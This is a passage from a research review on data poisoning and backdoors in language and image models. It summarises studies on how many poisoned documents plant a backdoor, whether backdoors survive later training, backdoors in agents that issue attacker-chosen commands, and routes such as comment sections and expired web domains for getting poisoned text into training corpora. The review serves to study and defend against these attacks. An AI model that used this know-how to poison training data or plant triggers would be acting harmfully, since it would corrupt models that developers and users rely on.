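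The fraction also suggests that one large enough example could replace many small ones, and Peinemann and colleagues prove a result of this kind. In their theorem, the attacker sees no clean examples and knows only general facts, such as how many there are, how large they can be and how the model is trained. A single poisoned example is still enough, with high probability, to give a linear classifier a backdoor that works on every clean input to which the attacker adds the trigger. If clean data do not vary in the direction of the poisoned example, the poisoned linear model gives the same answers on clean data as one trained only on clean data.

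The proof relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every clean example, so the clean examples have little effect on what the model learns along it. Their combined effect still grows with their number, and the poisoned example has to be long enough to outweigh it. With 10,000 clean examples in 4,096 dimensions, the poisoned example would have to be roughly 760 times as long as the longest clean one for us to be 99 per cent sure that the theorem applies.

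Such an example would be easy to detect, and the first step of the filtering algorithm, which discards points extremely far from the rest, would remove it. Peinemann and colleagues deliberately do not address detection. They also report 100 per cent success with much smaller examples on real datasets, including images and spam emails, so the theorem's requirement is conservative.

The result extends to networks with several layers and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The extension assumes sufficiently wide layers, an idealised, continuous form of training, and an attacker who knows a limit on how quickly the network's output can change near the poisoned example. It does not carry over easily to language models, because an attacker there can choose only text, and text yields activations within a limited range. No document can produce activations 760 times larger than those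 of all others, which may be why attacks on language models need many poisoned documents rather than one.

### When a stronger trigger works less well

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the attacker can make the trigger stronger in training than in use. For example, a sticker on a real stop sign can only be so conspicuous, but an attacker could make it much more conspicuous in the training pictures. In the paper's theory, making the training trigger stronger strengthens the backdoor only up to a point.

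The formula for ws shows why. Dividing it by s gives the learned weight, which is proportional to εs/(εs² + c), where c = (1 − ε)v + λ. With 5 per cent poison and c = 1, this weight is largest at s = 4.5. It is less than half as large at s = 1, where the trigger is too faint to affect training much. It is equally small at s = 20, because a small weight is enough to produce the desired output when the trigger is very strong. That small weight has little effect when the attacker later shows the model a trigger of normal strength. Flynn and colleagues derive an expression of the same form for the squared loss.

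The theoretical model has two classes of normally distributed data, with about as many dimensions as examples. The attacker adds the trigger to some examples of one class and relabels them as the other. The trigger must be nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes, which is realistic for triggers such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. Besides the peak in attack success, the theory predicts that accuracy on clean data will rise as the training trigger gets stronger, because strongly marked examples are easy to tell apart from the rest and so interfere less with the main task.

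Flynn and colleagues found both effects in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two classes of photographs with 5 per cent poison. This is awkward for a defender, because making a faint trigger moderately strong improves both the attack and the clean accuracy.

The theory also predicts that the most vulnerable direction is the one where clean data vary least, because a smaller v in the formula for ws means less resistance. The image network showed the same tendency. This is probably the part of the theory that applies best to text, because it depends on what the clean data lack. The peak is harder to apply to text, because a phrase is either present or absent and has no obvious equivalent of a sticker's brightness.

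### What the local share leaves out

The local share describes where an ideal learner would end up, but real training may not get there. Poisoned examples contribute only a tiny part of the training loss, so a model that ignored them entirely would hardly do worse on average. Earlier guarantees for backdoors have this problem. In some of those that Peinemann and colleagues review, the bound on the error for triggered inputs grows with the model's overall error divided by the poisoned share of the data. If the overall error is 1 per cent and the poisoned share is 0.1 per cent, the bound is 1,000 per cent, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The model could get every triggered input wrong and still have an overall error of 1 per cent.

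The number of examples must also matter. The local share is 100 per cent whether one document or 250 contain a unique string, but a model that sees the string only once may learn nothing lasting from it.

Which inputs count as the same kind is also not obvious, because it depends on the features the model has learned. Suppose an attacker uses a meaningless string as a trigger, and the model at first treats it like any other. If 2,250 clean documents contain such strings, the 250 poisoned ones have an effective local share of only 10 per cent. The share rises towards 100 per cent as the model learns to tell the trigger from other meaningless strings, and how soon that happens depends on how often the trigger appears in training.

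## Does the share of poisoned examples matter, or their number?

Adding clean data that lacks a backdoor's trigger doesn't change the share of poisoned examples among those that contain the trigger, so there is reason to expect that the extra data won't dilute the backdoor. Only experiments can show how many poisoned examples a model needs to learn the backdoor.

Earlier experiments set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to turn them into chatbots. Three of the four planted behaviours survived: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating the prompt after a trigger, and favouring certain products or false claims without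 any trigger. The fourth, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive. The gibberish behaviour also persisted when 0.001 per cent of the text (a million tokens) was poisoned, but not clearly at 0.0001 per cent.

Every model in these runs trained on the same amount of text, so the results could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. The difference is important because developers train larger models on more text. If a backdoor requires poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data, an attacker needs 100 million poisoned tokens for a dataset of 100 billion and 10 billion for a dataset of 10 trillion. If it requires a fixed number of poisoned documents, the attacker's work stays the same as the dataset grows, and there is more text to hide the documents in.

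### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the datasets grew, so the poisoned share fell. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make efficient use of computing power. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

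The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much the perplexity of a model's output rose when the trigger was added to 300 test prompts. A rise of more than 50 means visibly broken text. No model reliably acquired the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250. In Anthropic's published curves for 250 documents, the rise ends at about 240 for the smallest model and at roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. With 500 documents, it ends between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

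The curves also show when the backdoor appeared. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, gibberish began after 20 to 25 per cent of training, when the models had seen 100 to 125 of them. In the runs with 250, it began after 45 to 60 per cent of training for the three larger models (about 110 to 150 documents) and after 75 per cent for the smallest (about 190). Fewer than 250 documents were therefore enough. The threshold seems to lie between 100 and 200, and the runs with 100 documents may have ended just short of it.

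The larger models also saw more clean text, so comparing the four sizes changes two things at once. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden a real dilution effect from the extra text. Other runs kept model size fixed and used half or double the usual amount of clean text. At both sizes tested, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents despite this fourfold difference. That range is much narrower than the twentyfold difference between the smallest and largest models, but the result suggests that dilution is weak.

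### Why packing poison together weakens it

To test a wider range of poisoned shares, from 0.1 to 5 per cent, without training from scratch, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. After the same number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate was about the same at every share, although the runs with smaller shares had by then included up to 50 times as much other text.

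The distribution of poisoned examples across batches made some difference. In each gradient step, the model processes a batch of examples together (1,024 in these runs), averages the adjustments they imply, and changes its parameters once. When Souly and colleagues concentrated the poisoned examples in fewer batches, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor.

They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. All the examples in a batch act on the same version of the model, so a hundred similar ones produce nearly the same adjustment and are averaged into a single step. Spread over a hundred batches, the same examples produce a hundred steps, each starting where the previous one left the model. For instance, 1,024 poisoned examples can fill half of each of two batches or a tenth of each of ten, and spreading them over ten gives five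 times as many steps on poisoned data.

Another of their tests fits this idea. They trained Pythia on batches that contained only poisoned examples, and four of these were enough for a high success rate. That is only four steps but about 4,000 poisoned examples. The result was the same whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

The hypothesis would also explain why the number matters more than the share. In a larger dataset, the same poisoned documents lie further apart but still produce as many steps. This explanation works only if the model forgets each poisoned document very slowly. In the 13-billion-parameter runs with 250 poisoned documents, about a billion tokens of other text separated one from the next. Souly and colleagues leave a direct test to future work.

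### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the success rate, while raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. In a language-switching version of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate passed 80 per cent at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. Those examples made up 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1 per cent of the largest.

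"Near-constant" allows for a slight increase. For Llama, Souly and colleagues fitted the success rate with k poisoned examples among n as

0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ).

The predicted success rate is almost zero when k is 0 and approaches 86 per cent as k grows. To keep the rate the same, k has to grow with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only three or four more poisoned ones. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this one shouldn't be extrapolated to trillions of tokens.

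In the Llama experiment, each dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and the rest was harmless instructions. Poisoned examples therefore stayed at 50 per cent of the harmful requests, while their share of the whole dataset fell about a hundredfold. The experiment shows that adding harmless instructions doesn't weaken the backdoor, but it didn't test the effect of a hundred times as many refusals.

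The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the model is trained. Lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90. The order of the data mattered too, and for Llama, mixing the poison evenly through the data worked best. With all the poison at the end, 100 poisoned examples were enough but 20 were not, and fewer were needed after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. Training on clean data first seems to make a model harder to poison, but Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

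The poisoned model also became more cautious in general. Of 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous, the original Llama refused 6, a copy fine-tuned without poison refused 29, and a copy fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 refused 39. Most of the increase therefore came from the fine-tuning itself, and the rest could come from the refusal examples that accompanied the poison.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

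Clean data can even help a backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. Adding 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, cut the poisoned share from 100 per cent to less than 5. With those lists included, the copy answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English.

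Longer training does not explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still produced no German. The clean lists seem to help by providing a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always occurs with a request for numbers, so either could be the trigger for German. The clean lists contain such requests without German, which leaves the name. The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions, and also when they removed the names.

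They capture this in a simple regression model. With k poisoned and m clean examples, the fraction of the trait that the model shows after the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + qm)).

The variable q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3 per cent of the trait, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76 per cent. With only 250 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data raises this above 14 per cent. The number of poisoned examples therefore limits how much of the trait the model can learn, and the clean data determines how close it gets to that limit.

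In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists when it had 100,000 clean ones. Adding clean data helped the backdoor only up to a point, and weakened it once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues worked at far lower densities, perhaps because a page of gibberish is a much stronger signal than a list of numbers.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier, without any hidden signals. The classifier had learned to label digits from 0 to 4 as 7 when they carried a white patch. Adding clean pictures of the same digits to the training data raised the backdoor's success on other digits from 10 to 61 per cent. These experiments all used fine-tuning, and the language models had at most 8 billion parameters. Even so, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone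 could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### What later training removes

A backdoor planted in pretraining endangers users only if it survives later training. Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps and found that the German backdoor faded slowly. The speed depended on how they had arranged the poison, although every arrangement had started with a success rate near 100 per cent. In one test, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as many steps as the last. As the backdoor weakened, the model also stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

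Clean fine-tuning had a larger effect. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English, which almost completely removed Pythia's German backdoor. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30 per cent.

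That test favoured the defender, because the new training directly opposed the planted behaviour. Safety training likewise opposes compliance with harmful requests, the one behaviour that did not survive in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but ordinary chatbot training does not teach a model what to do after a gibberish trigger. Backdoors may therefore survive only when later training does not directly oppose them, though there is evidence against this rule. Souly and colleagues point to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models, although they had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

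Training can also weaken a backdoor without being designed to remove it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with coding agents whose backdoors worked 100 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on ordinary coding tasks cut this to 8 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters, 20 per cent for one with 7 billion and 7 per cent for one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, then left the rates almost unchanged at 7, 20 and 8 per cent.

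### Backdoors in agents

In the most demanding test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then trained each model to carry out tasks on a computer, using clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The attack succeeded if the finished agent issued a harmful command chosen by the attacker.

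They tested two types of trigger. One is ordinary text that can occur naturally in a user's request, and the other is a rare string that arrives in material from outside. They gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try produced the command. The table gives averages over three seeds, with the range in brackets.

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
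|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works is reasonable for an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes the rates look high. Per try, the largest model issued the command 50.9 per cent of the time with ordinary text and 1.8 per cent with the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8 per cent chance, about 44 per cent of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 tries. Only 10.5 per cent did, so the successes must have been concentrated in that small group of prompts, where the trigger worked about one time in six.

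On ordinary test prompts, the finished agents never issued the command, and they were about as capable as agents trained without poison.

Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with fewer poisoned documents, using one seed of the largest model. The success rate within 32 tries fell from 20.0 per cent to 0.8 per cent when they reduced the poisoned share tenfold, to 50,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the text, it was 1.4 per cent. The test had 1,000 prompts, so the last two figures differ by six prompts. In other runs, on datasets scaled to the size of the model, 250 documents never produced a success with either trigger.

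### Do the two studies conflict?

Poisoning with 250 documents was enough in one study but not in the other, but the documents differed greatly in length. Those used by Hu and colleagues had about 200 tokens each, calculated from the reported shares and document counts, while those used by Souly and colleagues had 1,680. The table therefore compares the doses in tokens, some of them rounded.

| Experiment | Documents | Poisoned tokens | Share | Result |
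|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 100 | 168,000 | 0.00006% | No reliable backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary text | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
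| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Measured in tokens, the agent runs with 250 documents received less than a third of the dose that had already failed to produce gibberish. The fairer comparison is the run with 2,500 documents, which received slightly more poisoned text than the successful gibberish models but gave the agent a backdoor that hardly ever worked. (The earlier results of Zhang and colleagues fit the gibberish figures well, with a clear effect at a million tokens and no clear one at 100,000.)

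Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the difference between the behaviours being taught. A model taught to produce gibberish only has to stop writing sensible text, since almost any nonsense counts. The agent has to reproduce one exact command in the middle of an unrelated task, in a format that first appears after pretraining. Anthropic limits its conclusion to simple, low-stakes backdoors and notes that earlier work had found it harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass safety training.

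The studies also differ in later training, which can raise a backdoor's success rate as well as lower it. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish straight after pretraining. Hu and colleagues write that those backdoors survived later training, but the original study did not test this for any of its 72 models. In the agents, success with the rare string was only 0.4 per cent after pretraining and rose to 13.1 per cent after fine-tuning, because the model first had to learn the format in which agents receive requests. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 10.5 per cent. With ordinary text instead of the rare string, the figures for the three stages were 30.2, 92.0 and 92.7 per cent.

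The counting method cannot explain the gap, since allowing 32 tries favours the agents. Neither can model size, because 4 billion parameters is well within the range that Souly and colleagues covered.

Chance strongly affects the results of the smaller agent experiments. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. Each model was trained once, on a different amount of text, and success did not consistently rise or fall with the poisoned share or the size of the model. The middle model's result is about five times its average in the main experiment, where it was trained on roughly ten times as many poisoned documents.

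So the agent results do not refute the finding that, for a given behaviour, the required number of poisoned examples hardly changes as clean data is added. Refuting it would take several runs with the same behaviour and poison but different amounts of clean text, which Hu and colleagues did not do. Their results do show that 250 documents is not a general threshold, since the required number can be hundreds or thousands of times larger for a specific action in a finished agent.

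### Are larger models easier to poison?

If the number of poisoned documents needed to corrupt a model stays constant as models grow, larger models are more exposed because they train on more text from more sources. The evidence is mixed on whether size itself makes a model more vulnerable.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 (0.5 to 2 per cent) were harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data. This trend was statistically significant for answering harmful requests and for political bias, neither of which involved a trigger. It was in the same direction, but not statistically significant, for a backdoor that inserted vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year. The Gemma 2 models showed the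 opposite trend, possibly because the smallest of them was unusually easy to poison.

In pretraining, Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of model size for only one of their attacks, which made models repeat their prompts. For a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, the curves from Souly and colleagues suggest that model size had a small effect at most. The backdoor appeared after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models and after 150 to 250 in the smallest.

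The trend is strongest in the agents. With ordinary text as the trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 per cent in the one with 4 billion. The largest model's worst run had a higher success rate than the best run of either smaller model. All three models trained on the same text with the same poison, so the share of poison can't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

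This does not seem to hold for every kind of poison. Zhan and colleagues found no consistent trend in coding agents between 3 and 30 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that larger models kept less of a preference shift without a trigger after fine-tuning, under 15 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters compared with about 40 per cent at 65 million.

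None of these pretraining experiments goes beyond 13 billion parameters or 260 billion tokens. In a dataset of 20 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used would make up about 0.000002 per cent of the text, nearly 80 times less than the smallest share at which they planted a backdoor. A model would have to retain what it learned from each poisoned document through some 80 billion tokens of other text before it reached the next one.

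## How much bad pretraining text changes what a model believes and represents?

A false claim about vaccines has to compete with all the other text about vaccines on the web, whereas a backdoor's trigger doesn't appear in clean text, so planting the false claim would probably take far more poisoned text. That text also has to reach the training data, and developers discard most of what web crawlers collect.

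### How much gets in

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption. Large image datasets were often lists of web addresses with captions, and some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share was at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent, depending on which of ten image datasets the buyer targeted. Wikipedia was vulnerable because its official snapshots copied articles on a predictable schedule and kept any vandalism present at the time, even if editors reverted it minutes later. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, six of the ten image datasets adopted checks that detect altered files.

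Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus, while 97 per cent come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues therefore estimated how much text outsiders could get into training data through comment sections. They multiplied three figures:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

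Graf and colleagues estimated three shares. The first is the share of crawled pages that have comments, based on a sample of 181,857 pages. The second is the share of comments that survive when software extracts a page's plain text. The third is the share of those pages that pass Dolma 3's filters for format, language and quality. The researchers replaced real comments in archived pages with test text and ran the pages through the pipeline, without posting anything on live websites.

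The result is about twice Wikipedia's share, but it's an upper limit, because someone would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach it. Only about 23 per cent of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues catalogued accepted posts without an account, and counting only those lowers the figure to 0.03 per cent. Both figures are shares of documents rather than of text. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, so if a typical page has 750 words, the comments would make up less than 0.01 per cent of the text.

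The filters removed poisoned pages only slightly more often than unaltered ones. Pages with test comments passed 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for pages with their original comments, probably because the filters assess whole pages. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. In a test of this step, strings of random characters survived in only 1.2 per cent of documents and a trigger string in 6.7 per cent, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting would therefore stop most of the backdoors that researchers have studied but let most plain assertions through.

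Advertisements do not work as a route for getting bad text into pretraining data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only after a browser runs the page's scripts.

### Propaganda in real training data

State media is the best-measured case of slanted text in real corpora. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a widely used set of filtered web crawls, for pages from state-funded or state-run news outlets, and recorded whether the government controls each outlet's editorial line. The last column of the table is the product of the two shares they reported.

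| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (2025) | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

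Controlled outlets also publish accurate information, such as football results, so these figures don't measure the share of false text. But they show how much the contamination fraction can vary between languages in one corpus. A government that could never supply 1 per cent of English text may already supply several per cent of the text in a smaller language.

In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. These figures apply the 2025 classification of outlets to every year; with the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent. The latest jump began in late 2024 because independent broadcasters started to block web crawlers. Their pages fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed much less. The jump therefore came from a loss of clean data rather than from more propaganda, a case that Huber's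 model excludes because it allows an adversary only to add data.

An overall share also doesn't show where the text is concentrated. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open corpus, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches for 1.64 per cent of all the documents, but for as many as 24 per cent of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. The second figure is close to a local share of poison. Li, Haider and colleagues had found 0.2 per cent for Chinese by counting pages on state outlets' own websites. The two teams used different corpora, but much of the gap may be due to other websites republishing the same articles.

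The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes millions of articles a year. Many researchers believe that these articles are aimed mainly at language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl has roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002 per cent of it.

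An article can be in Common Crawl's web archive without ending up in a model. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a false story about biological laboratories from the Russian broadcaster RT, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that Meta's filters may have removed them. But models rarely memorise a text they have seen only once or twice, so the articles could also have been in the training data even though the model could not reproduce them. Reproducing an article also does not show that a model believes it. Most of the Pravda articles appeared after this model's training data ended, so the test could not cover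 them.

Some developers now remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose makers excluded the Pravda network and other websites under EU sanctions.

Evidence from chatbots is contested. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found that only 5 per cent of 416 answers from four chatbots did so. It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers as repeating the claims when they had flagged them as disinformation. The chatbots cited Pravda websites in 34 answers, almost all to narrow questions about details that only Pravda had covered. The paper attributes this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable text is scarce, and finds little evidence of manipulation.

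The two explanations are compatible. In a data void, poisoned text makes up a large share of the text on the topic even if the total amount is tiny, so a flood of articles would have the most effect there. These chatbots could search the web, so neither study can separate what the models learned in training from what they looked up.

### What repeated claims do to a preference

Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned data of this kind. They wrote short question-and-answer texts favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed 40 texts about one pair into each model's pretraining data. They tested each model on 20 other texts about the same pair, checking whether it assigned a higher probability to the version favouring the chosen company than to the same text with the names swapped.

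A clean model with 65 million parameters favoured the chosen company 55.3 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 58.3 per cent when 0.001 per cent of the training tokens were poisoned, and to 73.9 per cent when 0.1 per cent were. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant far more poisoned tokens for a larger model. The table lists the runs for three of the five model sizes in order of the number of poisoned tokens, calculated from that ratio. The last two columns give the shift in preference, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

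| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Share | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
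| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 28 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

After pretraining, the shift in the model's preference between Boeing and Airbus tracks the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than their share of the data. Roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens moved the preference by about 10 points whether they made up 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of the data, and beyond a few million, adding more made hardly any difference. This looks like the pattern for backdoors. It is surprising because a larger dataset should also contain more clean text about the two companies.

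Clean text may have diluted the poison less than its volume suggests. The test texts came from the same handwritten set as the poison and had the same format, and ordinary web pages seldom contain short dialogues declaring that Citroën is better than Renault. Poison may have made up close to 100 per cent of the training text with that wording. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Model size and the amount of clean text changed together in these runs, so the runs can't separate the two explanations.

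Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests, removed more of the effect in larger models. By contrast, the backdoors in computer-using agents grew stronger in larger models and survived later training. One possible reason is that instruction tuning includes many ordinary questions and answers, which overlap with the poisoned texts. The test also switched to the tuned model's chat format, which may have weakened the link to the poisoned texts. With so few test texts, shifts of two or three points are hard to distinguish from noise.

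State propaganda gives a larger-scale example. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on state-coordinated Chinese articles. After as few as 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if nothing had changed. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. But these articles made up a separate final stage of training, without competing text from elsewhere, and this favours propaganda far more than making it a few per cent of an ordinary corpus.

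Waight and colleagues also looked for the effect in commercial models, whose training data is secret. In 75.3 per cent of comparisons, nine annotators rated answers to questions asked in Chinese as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than answers to the same questions in English. Across 37 countries, models were more favourable to a government in its own country's language where the press was less free. The researchers report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in an article for the political science site Good Authority. These comparisons are correlational, and planted articles are only one possible cause. Censorship also removes criticism, so a model could learn a favourable view from text that contains no propaganda.

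### Medical misinformation

Medicine is a harder test because clean text on most medical subjects is plentiful and largely agrees. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Oermann and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, the hospital where Oermann works, reports that corrupting 0.001 per cent of the training data was enough to significantly raise the risk of harmful answers.

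Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent. TechSpot reports that when 0.001 per cent of the data was misinformation, more than 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information. The 7 per cent figure is hard to interpret without the clean model's error rate, since clean models also make medical mistakes.

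A million tokens of misinformation may be a sizeable part of the dataset's text on vaccines, even though it is only a thousandth of a per cent of the whole. If vaccines accounted for 0.01 per cent of the dataset, or 10 million tokens, about 10 per cent of the vaccine text would be misinformation. The same million tokens spread over all of medicine would make up a much smaller share. TechSpot describes other runs in which the researchers replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant information on one of three topics. Those models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the misinformation didn't mention. The share of misinformation within the targeted topic cannot explain this by itself. The models may have learned something more general, such as a careless style of medical writing.

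Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned, which fits the theory that a small amount of contamination hardly affects average performance. Checking the models' answers against a database of known medical relationships worked better, catching 91.9 per cent of the harmful content.

### Text about AI

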